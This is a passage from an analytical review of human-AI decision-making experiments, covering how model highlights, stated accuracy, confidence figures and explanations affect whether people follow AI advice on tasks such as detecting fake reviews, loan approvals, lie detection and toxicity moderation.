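In their third experiment, Lai and colleagues compared highlights from the linear model with highlights from BERT, the neural language model. BERT classified 90.9% of the test reviews correctly, about 15 more out of 320 than the linear model. Participants saw no predicted labels, so BERT's better accuracy could help them only through the highlighted words. Half the participants first took a tutorial with ten examples.

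BERT's highlights came in two versions, one based on attention and the other on LIME. Attention is a set of numbers inside the network that govern how much it draws on each word. These numbers are never negative, so the highlights based on them were unsigned. LIME's estimates of a word's importance can be positive or negative, so its highlights were signed.

People did best with the linear model's highlights, worse with BERT's LIME highlights and worst with BERT's attention highlights. These differences were all significant (p < 0.001). Training helped with every kind of highlight, but the best group, which had training and the linear model's highlights, reached only about 70% accuracy.

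LIME and attention pick different words and also differ in whether the highlights are signed, so comparing them is a less clean test of signed against unsigned highlights than the second experiment. Attention may have done badly partly because it picked less useful words.

A more accurate model can give less useful highlights. The linear model gives "my" the same weight in every review, so what a person learns from seeing it in red also applies to the next review. BERT interprets each word in the context of the others, so the same word can matter in one review and hardly at all in the next. Part of BERT's accuracy may also depend on combinations of words, which colouring ten words separately cannot show.

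Lai (2022), in *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making*, compared the words that several models and methods pick out as important. BERT's important words were more varied than those of simpler models, which leaves a person with more to learn from the same ten examples. The methods also disagreed about which words mattered to BERT, and in the hotel reviews their overlap was much closer to chance than it was for the simpler models. At least some of BERT's highlights must therefore have been a poor guide to how it reached its answers.

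This experiment also complicates the objection about counting colours. LIME's highlights are signed and are meant to reflect the answers of BERT, the better model. If people simply adopted the answer the colours suggested, they should have been at least as accurate with BERT's LIME highlights as with the linear model's highlights, but they were less accurate. Either LIME's ten words often failed to add up to BERT's answer, or people used more than the words' colour. The published results don't show which.

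### What remains when the highlights are gone

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used the same hotel reviews to test whether highlights teach people anything. Participants saw highlights only during training, because highlights during the test might have revealed the model's answer. They saw a test review after every two training reviews, so that they had little time to forget.

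Participants first guessed how the model would classify a review, rather than judging whether it was genuine, as in the 2020 experiments. They then edited the review to lower the model's confidence in its answer, without changing the experience it described. For instance, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but could not add a complaint about the staff. The model's answer and confidence changed as they typed, so they could test their ideas about its behaviour.

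Highlights did not help people guess the model's answer. With a linear model, people who had trained with highlights guessed correctly 54.5% of the time, and those who had trained without them 53.1%. No kind of highlight made a significant difference with BERT either. The groups had only about 25 people each, so the study could have missed a small benefit, but the result fits the weak effect of the tutorials in 2020.

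In the editing task, most of the benefit of the highlights disappeared when they were removed. During training, people who saw the linear model's highlights got the model to change its answer on 36.7% of the reviews, compared with 8.2% for people without them. After the highlights were removed, the figures were 16.0% and 15.0%. People who had trained with highlights still lowered the model's confidence by about three points more than the others, so they had kept some of the benefit.

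A short list of words worked much better. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT's answers on thousands of further reviews, and it matched 88.2% of them. They highlighted words by this model's weights and also showed participants its 20 strongest words for each answer. In the test, without this help, these participants changed BERT's answer on 31.6% of the reviews, compared with 12.4% for people who had trained without explanations. LIME, which explained BERT one review at a time, gave no such benefit. A simple model can apparently teach people something useful about a complex one, even if it imitates it imperfectly.

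Yet the people who had learned the lists were no better at guessing BERT's answers. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn individual associations without understanding how the model combines them. A person can edit a review just by spotting "my" and removing it, but predicting the answer means weighing all the clues against one another, which is hard to do in one's head. Signed highlights show much of this weighing on the screen, which may be why they raised accuracy by ten points in 2020 when a tutorial on the same words did so little.

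## Stating the model's accuracy: true, false and observed figures

In the 2019 hotel experiment, people who saw the model's predicted label and its true accuracy of 87% judged 74.6% of the reviews correctly. Lai and Tan tested whether the number itself mattered by showing other groups the same labels with false accuracy figures.

### A claimed accuracy of 50%

These groups read that the model was about 70%, 60% or 50% accurate, although its labels were right 87% of the time. Their agreement with the labels fell only slightly as the claimed figure fell. Even people who read "50%" followed the labels significantly more often than people who saw no figure.

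In this task, a label that is right half the time is worth nothing. Let s be the share of deceptive reviews that the model labels "deceptive", and f the share of genuine reviews that it also labels "deceptive". Half the reviews are of each kind, so

accuracy = (s + 1 − f) / 2

If accuracy is 50%, s must equal f, so the model is as likely to label a genuine review deceptive as it is a deceptive one. The chance that a review is deceptive is therefore still one in two after the person sees its label.

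This depends on the even split. Suppose only 10 reviews in 100 are fake, and a model flags all 10 along with 50 genuine ones. It labels only 50 reviews correctly, but every review it labels genuine is genuine, which is useful to know.

Someone who would otherwise guess does no worse by copying a label that is no better than chance, so agreeing with a "50%" model isn't a mistake in itself. But people agreed more when shown that figure than when shown none, which is puzzling. Without a figure, a person might reasonably suppose that the model does better than chance, and reading "50%" should lower that opinion.

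The small difference between 87% and 60% is easier to defend, because agreement need not rise point for point with the stated accuracy. A person who would otherwise be guessing does best to follow every label from a model that is right 60% of the time. If they accepted a random 60% of its labels and chose the opposite for the rest, they would be right in only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases.

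### Poor numeracy or added detail?

For some participants, Lai and Tan added to the 50% statement that the model "is correct 5 out of 10 times". Their agreement with the model was about 10% lower than with the 50% statement alone (p < 0.001), and their accuracy was about 7% lower (p = 0.003). Neither result differed significantly from that for the label alone, so the extra words had removed the effect of the figure.

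The clearer wording made people less accurate because it helped them understand a false claim about the model, which led them to reject labels that were usually right.

Lai and Tan cite earlier research in which ordinary people, and even doctors, had trouble interpreting and acting on numbers. Frequencies are often easier to understand than percentages. A reader might read "50%" as a middling score, while "5 out of 10" makes it easier to picture the five wrong answers.

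Another explanation is that any detail makes a label more convincing, as highlights on random words did in the same experiment. This can't fully explain the result, because the frequency wording added detail but reduced agreement. Poor numeracy can't fully explain it either, because it doesn't explain why a number that people misunderstand would make them agree with the model more. Both may contribute if a figure makes the model look more credible until the reader understands what it implies. People may also assume that anyone who mentions a model's accuracy is recommending the model.

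### Stated accuracy before and after a trial run

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, varied the stated accuracy without lying. They built four models that predicted correctly for 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% of 500 speed-dating participants, then used 40 other dates for which all four models made identical predictions. Every stated figure was true of one of the models, and everyone saw the same predictions.

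The 1,994 Mechanical Turk workers read about a speed dater and their date, including how the dater rated the date's looks, intelligence and other qualities. They predicted whether the dater wanted to meet again, saw the model's prediction, and could then change their answer. Some workers saw no accuracy figure, and the others saw one of the four.

In the first experiment in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), people who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than people who read 60% or 70% or saw no figure. Final answers agreed with the model's about 75% of the time without a figure and 80% with the two highest figures. Unlike in the hotel result, the low figures made no detectable difference compared with no figure. One possible reason is that people in the dating task had committed to an answer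 before they saw the model's, which may have made them harder to sway with a stated accuracy. The experiment had no 50% figure, so it did not repeat Lai and Tan's most surprising comparison.

After twenty dates, each person saw on a screen how often they and the model had been right. The model's score was 80% for everyone. The stated accuracy still had a significant but much smaller effect on the next twenty dates. Before the feedback, it accounted for 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it, and afterwards for 1.4%. He et al. therefore overstate these results when they write that observed accuracy cancelled out the effect of stated accuracy.

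Agreement rose after the feedback in every group, even among people who had read that the model was 95% accurate and then learned that it had been right only 80% of the time. Yin and colleagues suggest that people compared the model with themselves. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model on the first twenty dates, so the feedback gave nearly everyone a reason to follow it more. A designer could have people try the task before they see any advice, so that they know how much they need it.

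Two further experiments varied the observed accuracy. The stated figure, 60% or 90%, still mattered when the model had been correct on all of the first twenty dates, but it no longer made a detectable difference when the model had been correct on 55% of them. The last experiment widened the gap between the stated figures to 50% and 90%, and the stated figure then had an effect even after people had watched the model do badly. Observed accuracy changed how often people followed the model regardless of the stated figure.

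Participants gave the twenty cases they saw far more weight than so small a sample warrants, even considering that they had read only that the earlier data set was "large". A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time by chance. Pooling a result of 16 out of 20 with the 500 earlier cases would lower an estimate of 90% only to 89.6%. Yin and colleagues note that giving the new cases this much weight is sensible if they differ from those used to test the model, since the stated accuracy may then no longer apply. But an unlucky start could also make people give up on a good model.

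### A figure of 75% on loan applications

He and colleagues asked whether people follow accurate systems too rarely because they don't understand accuracy percentages. Their 281 participants decided whether to approve ten loan applications, using details such as income and credit history. Each person decided alone, saw the system's advice and decided again. One group saw only the advice, and another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third group read the same figure followed by an analogy, which likened the system's reliability to the accuracy of a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine's protection against covid, or the punctuality of French trains.

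The stated accuracy figure did not significantly change how often people followed the advice. People were right in 54% of cases without the figure and 55% with it, although the system was right about seven of the ten applications. This fits the dating experiment, where only figures of 90% or more made a difference.

People who read an analogy were right in only 48% of cases, significantly fewer than in the other groups. They found familiar analogies more useful, but familiarity had no significant effect on how often they followed the advice. Some people distrusted the analogy itself. One participant, who thought weather forecasts were usually wrong, found it ironic that a forecast was used to illustrate 75% accuracy. The researchers, He and colleagues, suspect that the analogies drew attention to the risk that the system was wrong without helping people see when it was.

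People's skill with numbers did not predict their reliance either, with or without an analogy. This is some evidence that poor numeracy does not explain the hotel results, but participants rated their own numeracy, and "75%" is harder to misread than a "50%" that means the system is useless. He et al. think it more likely that people overestimated their own ability. In a pilot study without any advice, 20 people were right about only 43% of the applications. Someone who thinks they are right 80% of the time has good reason to ignore a system with a stated accuracy of 75%, however well they understand the figure.

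### Confidence in a single answer

People can use an accuracy figure to decide whether to prefer the model in general, but they can use its confidence to decide when to follow it. The model in the earlier example is right in 99% of one half of its cases and 73% of the other. Suppose it advises a person who is right 80% of the time on both halves. If the person knows only the model's overall accuracy of 86%, they do best to follow every label. With a reliable confidence figure for each case, they can follow the model on the first half and their own judgement on the second, and be right 89.5% of the time.

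The gain disappears if the person is less accurate than the model even where the model is unsure. Hotel reviewers who guess should follow a label whether it is 73% or 99% likely to be right. Cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too, so the 80% assumed for the second half may be too high.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy reported an early test in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020). As He and colleagues summarise it, people switched to the model's answer more often when it came with high confidence than with low confidence or no confidence figure. Explanations showing which features mattered most did not have this effect. People chose better when to follow the model, but their decisions did not become more accurate. Zhang and colleagues thought this might depend on whether people know things the model doesn't.

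*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), a small later experiment, was more encouraging. In it, 108 people answered each of 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes first alone, then with an AI suggestion, and then with one of six additions to the suggestion, such as a written explanation or a display of the AI's confidence beside an estimate of the person's own confidence.

In the published counts for all the groups together, the AI was right 77.5% of the time, while people were right 65% of the time alone and 68% after seeing its suggestions. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, people corrected themselves in only 42% of cases, and when their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept it in 54%. They could therefore have done better by following the AI more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong.

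The 18 people who saw confidence levels became significantly more accurate (p = 0.004). They also rated the AI as more accurate, but their rated trust in it fell from 5.2 to 5.0, which was not a significant change. Confidence levels may improve decisions without raising trust because they give people reasons to doubt some answers and accept others.

The evidence is thin, however. Everyone saw the three versions of a question in the same order, so part of the improvement may come from seeing the question again. The group was tiny, and Chen and colleagues label some of the other displays inconsistently in their results, so we can't safely rank the confidence display against them.

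### Rejecting a verdict of "deceptive"

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) varied an AI's accuracy, confidence and verdict in one experiment. The 373 participants read statements about having surgery, being in or causing a car accident, or missing a deadline at work. Some of the writers had mixed lies into their accounts. An invented AI scored each statement from −50 (certainly deceptive) to +50 (certainly truthful), and participants scored it on the same scale. Half of the participants believed the AI was 54% accurate and half believed it was 89% accurate, and in each case its verdicts were right about that often.

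When the AI's verdict was "deceptive", people's scores were on average 19.4 points closer to the truthful end of the scale than the AI's. When its verdict was "truthful", their scores were only 5.3 points closer to the deceptive end. The shift away from "deceptive" verdicts was larger with the weak model (21.8 points) than with the strong one (17.0).

Loconte and colleagues had expected people to stay closer to confident predictions when the model was accurate. Instead, people's scores moved further from the AI's as its confidence rose, especially when it called a statement deceptive. Loconte and colleagues interpret this as an aversion to high confidence, but a simpler explanation is possible. Suppose people settle between their own opinion and the AI's score:

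deviation = (1 − w)(h − a)

Here h is the score the person would have given alone, a is the AI's score, and w is the weight they give the AI. The AI's scores lay about 25 points from the middle on average, so the two average deviations give

(1 − w)(h + 25) = 19.4

(1 − w)(h − 25) = −5.3

The solution is a weight of about one half and a personal opinion of about +14, on the truthful side. Someone who starts at +14 and moves halfway towards the AI ends up 9.5 points from a hesitant score of −5 and 29.5 points from a confident score of −45. The deviation triples even though the person gives both scores the same weight. Calculated separately for each model, the weight is about 40% for the weak one and 60% for the strong one, so stating the accuracy seems to have led people to give the stronger model more weight, roughly as it should.

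Participants' leaning towards "truthful" is what psychologists call truth bias. People normally assume that others are honest, and they may hesitate to call someone a liar. If a false accusation is k times as bad as a missed lie, it makes sense to accept a verdict of "deceptive" only if its chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). For someone who considers a false accusation twice as bad, that threshold is 67%, so they should accept accusations from the 89% model and reject those from the 54% model. But participants only had to guess whether each statement was true, and their caution made those guesses less accurate.

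Loconte and colleagues measured how well people and models distinguished truthful from deceptive statements using the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen truthful statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen deceptive one. The strong model alone reached 0.90, while people who saw its judgements reached 0.76. People who saw the weak model's judgements reached 0.57, not significantly different from that model's 0.54.

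These people had still used the AI. Without help, people usually do little better than chance at detecting lies, so a score of 0.76 probably means that the strong model influenced them a lot. The experiment had no unaided group to confirm this. It also cannot show that people should have given more weight to confidence, because Loconte and colleagues assigned the confidence levels at random. A score of −45 was no more likely to be right than one of −5, though participants could not have known this.

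### Letting people overrule the model

In an earlier experiment, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020, *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*) did include an unaided group, and found that seeing the model's judgement hardly affected people. They collected short descriptions of people's plans for the coming week. Some writers described a real plan, and others pretended that someone else's plan was their own. A classifier that used the kinds of words in each description labelled 69% of the test statements correctly.

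The researchers hoped people would notice things the classifier couldn't. For example, if someone claims they will take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, a reader may know that it doesn't go there. Some judges worked alone, while others started from the model's score on a slider and could move it either freely or by at most 10 points out of 100.

| Who decided | Accuracy | Truthful statements recognised | Lies recognised |
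|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 50% | 78% | 24% |
| People free to overrule the model | 51% | 76% | 25% |
| People who could move the score by up to 10 points | 67% | 74% | 60% |
| Model alone | 69% | 60% | 76% |

People who could overrule the model freely did no better than people who never saw its judgement. Both groups' verdicts matched the model's in 47% of cases. Those who could overrule the model recognised more of the truthful statements than it did, but judged three-quarters of the lies to be truthful. The limit of 10 points preserved most of the model's accuracy by preventing people from changing most of its verdicts, which leaves them little agency.

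Kleinberg and Verschuere's results don't support letting people decide only where the model is unsure. They checked the 180 statements to which the model had given a probability of deception between 40% and 60%. People free to overrule the model judged about 55% of these correctly, and the model about 62%. These judges would have gained little from seeing the model's confidence, since their own judgement was no better than the model's even when it was unsure.

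In the hotel experiments, a label drew people strongly towards the model's judgement, while here a score on a slider had no visible effect on agreement. The instructions here said that an AI program had judged the statements, but gave no figure for its accuracy. In the 2025 experiment, participants who were shown an accuracy of 89% stayed closer to the AI's judgements than those who were shown 54%. This suggests that the missing figure was part of the reason the score had no visible effect, but the statements and models also differed between the experiments. A word such as "deceptive" may also be easier to adopt than the position of a slider, which people may be tempted to move.

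### What the law requires

Courts and legislators have asked for information about a model's limits but have not settled how to show it to the person deciding. *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin ruling on COMPAS that Lai and Tan cite, requires written warnings in any presentence report that contains a COMPAS score. The judge reads this report before choosing a sentence. The report must disclose that the company treats its method as a trade secret, that some studies have questioned whether the software disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. It must also explain that the scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.

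These warnings give the judge reasons for doubt, but they don't state the model's accuracy or otherwise indicate how much doubt is appropriate. They are also the same for every defendant. The experiments that stated accuracy as a percentage don't show how a judge would respond to these warnings.

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that scores job applicants or borrowers, to declare the system's accuracy and the measures used in the instructions for use. These instructions go to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, normally before any particular decision arises. The deployer must assign human oversight to people with suitable training, and the system's design must allow them to understand its limitations and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The Act does not require the accuracy figure to appear on the screen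 when a loan officer considers an application.

These duties do not yet apply. The Act originally set a start date of August 2026 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and August 2027 for systems built into regulated products. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

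By the time a loan officer uses the system, the model's stated accuracy may no longer hold for the applicants they see. In the dating experiments, people adjusted quickly once they saw how the model performed on twenty new cases. A loan officer seldom gets such feedback, because a rejected applicant never has the chance to repay.

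## Beer reviews, law-school questions and toxic comments: people about as accurate as the model

Copying the model paid off for people in the 2019 hotel experiment, who were otherwise guessing, but it stops paying when the person is about as good as the model. Suppose a person is right in a share a of cases and the model in a share m. Where the two would have disagreed, the person adopts the model's answer in a share s of cases, with no idea which of them is right. Their accuracy then changes by

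s(m − a)

Switching to the model's answer gains a correct answer if only the model was right, loses one if only the person was right, and makes no difference if both were wrong.

For the hotel group that saw a label and the real heatmap, s was roughly 57% and m − a was 36 points, so blind switching would have added about 20 points. The group gained 21. If m and a are equal, blind switching adds nothing however often people do it, so a screen helps only if it leads them to switch in the right cases.

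### Two judges who are each right 80% of the time

How much a person and a model can gain by working together depends on whether they make the same mistakes. For example, on a task with two possible answers, each might be right in 80 cases out of 100.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 80 |
| Only the person right | 16 | 0 |
| Only the model right | 16 | 0 |
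| Both wrong | 4 | 20 |
| Best possible joint accuracy | 96% | 80% |

If the person's and the model's mistakes are unrelated, someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right in 96 cases out of 100. That requires settling all 32 disagreements correctly. Tossing a coin would settle 16 of them correctly on average, which brings the total back to 80.

If the person and the model are each right 80% of the time and make identical mistakes, they never disagree, so choosing between their answers can't raise accuracy above 80%. Their agreement is also weaker evidence that an answer is right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree in 68 cases out of 100 and be right in 64 of those, or 94%. With identical mistakes, the answers they agree on are right only 80% of the time, though the agreement probably feels just as reassuring.

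If a person and a model are both right 80% of the time, telling the person the model's accuracy doesn't help them decide which answer is right when they disagree. They need information about the specific case, such as the model's confidence or a reason they can check.

### Three tasks with equal accuracy

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies, including both hotel papers, in which explanations seemed to help people. In all eight, the AI alone would have done better than people using its help. The researchers therefore set up three tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good.

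In two of the tasks, Mechanical Turk workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 Amazon book reviews were positive or negative. In the third, they answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, each with four options. In pilot studies, unaided accuracy was 87% for beer, 85% for books and 67% for the law questions. The researchers then picked reviews so that the AI, a neural language model, got exactly 84% right. It got 65% of the law questions right.

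Every assisted screen showed the AI's label and its confidence, and one showed only those. A second also explained the predicted answer, by highlighting the words that supported it in a review or giving an argument of at most two sentences for a law question. A third explained the two most likely answers, and in reviews its highlights distinguished the words that supported each one. A fourth, adaptive screen explained one answer when the AI was confident and two when it wasn't.

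LIME produced the highlights, and a second version of the adaptive screen used phrases that one of the researchers picked by hand. A researcher also wrote all the arguments for the law questions, by shortening a textbook's explanations of the correct answers and making up equally confident ones for the incorrect answers.

About 100 people saw each screen, and they learned after every answer whether they were right. They earned five cents for each review they judged correctly, plus 50 cents for scoring above 90% or a dollar for above 95%. Someone who copied the AI on every review would have earned neither bonus.

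On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% when they saw the AI's label and confidence, which was five points above the AI itself. Switching to the AI's answer regardless of the case could have added at most two points, so most of the gain must have come from people following the AI in the right cases, or from rereading a review when the AI disagreed with them. Showing the label and confidence raised accuracy by a fifth relative to unaided people on the law questions (about 13 points, if unaided people did as well as in the pilot), but by only 2.2% on book reviews. Every assisted group on every task did better than both the AI and people alone.

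None of the explanations made people significantly more accurate than showing them just the model's label and confidence. On beer reviews, people who saw an explanation of the predicted answer were right 88% of the time. Even the hand-picked phrases made no significant difference to accuracy, although 70% of the beer group who saw them called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence.

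People could have reached the 89% by following the AI when it was confident and using their own judgement otherwise. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 beer reviews where its confidence was highest, and on 18 of the other 25. Someone who followed it on the first 25 and relied on their own judgement, which was 82% accurate, on the rest would get 44.5 of 50 right on average, or 89%. Only 27% of the 90 people who mentioned using confidence gave an explicit cut-off, and people may also do worse than 82% on the reviews where the AI was less confident. Still, the calculation suggests that a confidence figure already gives people most of what they can easily use, and that to add more, an explanation would have to help them with individual reviews on which the AI is unsure.

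Every screen with a label also gave a confidence figure, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement over people alone came from the label and how much from the confidence.

### More agreement with right and wrong labels alike

On beer reviews and law questions, explaining only the predicted answer changed people's behaviour in a way the averages don't show. People became more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Beer reviews have only two possible answers, so people agreed with the AI more often in both cases (r_c and r_w both rose).

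The two effects nearly cancelled because the AI was right on 42 reviews and wrong on eight. With that split, a one-point gain in people's accuracy where the AI was right makes up for a five-point loss where it was wrong. A designer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss that the explanations made people worse at catching the AI's errors.

Bansal and colleagues designed the adaptive screen to counter this, and it lowered agreement with the AI when the AI was unsure. Accuracy didn't rise, and the counts above help to explain why. In the less confident half of the beer reviews, the AI was still right 18 times out of 25, so doubting it helps only a person who can then work out the right answer. In the more confident half, people could have improved on the AI only by finding its one wrong label among 25.

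For book reviews, by contrast, explaining the predicted answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found its mistakes obvious and then learned to rely on it less. Among participants whose comments the researchers analysed, 30% of those judging book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for law questions.

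The researchers attribute the small overall gain on books to overlapping mistakes, since the AI was seldom right on reviews that people found hard. This is slightly at odds with their remark that most people correctly judged the reviews the AI got wrong, which would have let them correct many of its mistakes. People may have stopped paying attention to the AI.

### Red words in toxic comments

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested highlights and labels separately, which the beer and law experiments had not done. They first asked 54 people whether each of 96 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages was toxic. Other people then guessed what share of the 54 had called each comment toxic: under a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three-quarters, or more. The label showed the range the model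 predicted, and red highlights marked the words it classified as toxic. When the model classified a comment as harmless, few or no words were highlighted.

The researchers wanted the model to make enough mistakes for people to correct, so they chose comments on which it had been 50% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 37.5% when they measured it against newly collected opinions. People without the model's help were right 54.4% of the time, considerably more often than the model.

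| Screen | Accuracy | Agreement with model | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments called toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% |
| Label | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% |
| Label and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% |
| Model alone | 37.5% | 100% | 39.6% | 22.9% |

Showing the label raised people's agreement with the model by ten points, even though the instructions called it "not entirely reliable". This is equivalent to switching in about 18% of the cases where they would have disagreed. Switching at that rate regardless of whether the label was right would have lowered accuracy by three points. The observed drop of about two points was not significant, but the experiment could reliably detect only effects of around five points or more. People may have been slightly selective about which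 labels they accepted, but the data are equally consistent with no selectivity.

Highlights alone did not change how often people agreed with the model, whereas signed highlights in the 2020 hotel experiment had made people agree with it more. Red words can suggest that a comment is toxic, but they can't easily show which of four ranges the model predicted.

The highlights did change the kind of mistake people made. People missed significantly more toxic comments (false negatives) and wrongly flagged significantly fewer harmless ones (false positives). Carton and colleagues think people concentrated on the red words and overlooked toxicity elsewhere in the comment. A comment with no red words may also look harmless by contrast. When people could also see the model's predicted label, adding highlights shifted both rates in the same directions as before, but not significantly.

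Whether this shift is an improvement depends on how common toxic comments are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. The researchers aimed for an even split between toxic and harmless comments, and with that split highlights raise total errors from about 23 to 24 in 100. In the original Wikipedia data, only about one comment in ten was toxic. If people made each kind of mistake at the same rate there, highlights would reduce total errors from about 19 to 15.5 in 100, but people would still miss more toxic comments than without them. These figures are only a rough guide, because people would probably adjust to seeing fewer toxic comments.

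The clearest benefit of highlights was speed. Adding a label raised the average time per comment from 10.2 to 11.9 seconds, apparently because people stopped to reconcile it with their own opinion, and highlights brought the time back to 10.0. That may not help content moderation, since people might use the extra seconds to notice that the label is wrong. Two simpler kinds of highlight, one of which marked words from a fixed list regardless of context, did about as well as the full version.

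Highlights may be the wrong kind of explanation for this task, since people can easily find the offensive word but struggle to judge how others will take it. *BiasX* (2023) reports an experiment with over 450 participants in which written explanations helped people recognise subtly toxic posts. But when the model missed the prejudice in a post, its explanation could be useless or misleading.

### The average over 106 experiments

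*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, which appeared in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports every result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary, with a correction for small samples. On this scale, the beer-review gain from 82% to 89% is about 1.

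On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people alone were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which used the same design and a 73% accurate AI for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, they went from 81% to 90%. The AI was less accurate than people on the bird task, so following it at random would have lowered their score. They must have recognised many of the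 cases where it was right and they were wrong.

Part of the contrast may arise because people had the final say in over 95% of the systems. Someone who mostly sticks to their own answers gives up little when the AI is worse than they are, but a lot when it is better. This can't explain cases where the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

The analysis found no significant effect of showing explanations or a confidence figure. The average against the better of the two was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without, and −0.12 with a confidence figure and −0.29 without. These comparisons are between different experiments with different tasks, so they are weaker evidence than the beer and law results, where people were randomly assigned to screens. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so any average is a poor predictor of how a particular system will perform.

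Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the papers, decide which to include and extract the numbers. The agents collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (−0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most experiments never measured the AI by itself, and it weakens to −0.20 when eight unusual experiments are left out. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

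This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. They may have produced those gains without helping anyone spot errors. On decision tasks the AI was usually much better than the people, so explanations that only persuaded people to follow it would have had the same effect. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory. Many of the new studies also concern writing and other open-ended work, where the AI contributes a draft rather than a decision.

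### Crowd workers and small stakes

Most participants in the beer, law and toxicity experiments earned cents for answers that affected nobody. People with more at stake might weigh a model's advice more carefully. Bansal and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to experts in fields such as medicine.

Carelessness alone doesn't seem to explain the findings. The results barely changed when Carton and colleagues removed the 22 participants with unusually low scores, and the people judging beer reviews were offered a bonus they couldn't earn by copying the model. In the 2024 meta-analysis, the average effect of combining person and AI, compared with the better of the two alone, was −0.29 for crowd workers and −0.14 for everyone else, and the difference between the groups was not significant. The 2026 analysis gives the objection more support, since AI improved crowd workers' results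 less than other participants', compared with working alone. But people who are not crowd workers often do different tasks, and many are students who also have little at stake, so neither analysis isolates the effect of having something to lose.

Higher stakes also change what counts as a good result. All these experiments counted every mistake equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology or bail decisions, it can make sense to keep a person involved even if they lower average accuracy, provided they catch the rare errors that do the most harm. With the beer reviews, explanations made people accept more wrong labels but left overall accuracy unchanged. The same effect could do serious harm in these higher-stakes decisions.

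## Judging tutors' praise: a label with highlights or with written reasons

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared how 47 trained tutors and 48 crowd workers, recruited online through Prolific, used a model's advice when deciding whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Both groups first studied guidelines that define effective praise as sincere, specific and directed at the student's effort rather than their ability, so "Good job" doesn't qualify.

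The 216 pieces of praise came from a training exercise in which tutors responded to an imaginary student who had solved a maths problem. Two senior tutors judged which praise was effective, and a learning scientist settled their disagreements. GPT-4 matched these verdicts 88% of the time when its prompt included the guidelines and four examples.

Every participant judged 20 responses on each of five screens. One screen had no AI help and one showed GPT-4's label alone. The other three added highlights, written reasons or both to the label. On the four screens with AI help, the researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 80%, so it made four mistakes, calling three effective responses ineffective and one ineffective response effective. They also made the first five labels correct so that early mistakes would not put people off. This may have made people more willing to accept the next 15, which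 included all four mistakes.

| Screen | Tutors' accuracy | Novices' accuracy | Tutors' seconds per item | Novices' seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% | 71.4% | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| Label | 70.3% | 74.2% | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Label and highlights | 70.7% | 76.2% | 11.1 | 12.6 |
| Label and written reasons | 72.6% | 74.8% | 10.3 | 11.9 |
| Label, highlights and reasons | 72.9% | 76.8% | 11.9 | 12.1 |

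AI help made people significantly more accurate overall (p = 0.009), but both groups would have done better by copying every label. Neither highlights nor written reasons changed accuracy significantly compared with the label alone, and both added about four to six seconds per item. Highlights had saved time in the experiment on toxic comments, but here people needed only about seven seconds to judge an unmarked response, so there was little reading time to save.

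### Mistakes people would have made anyway

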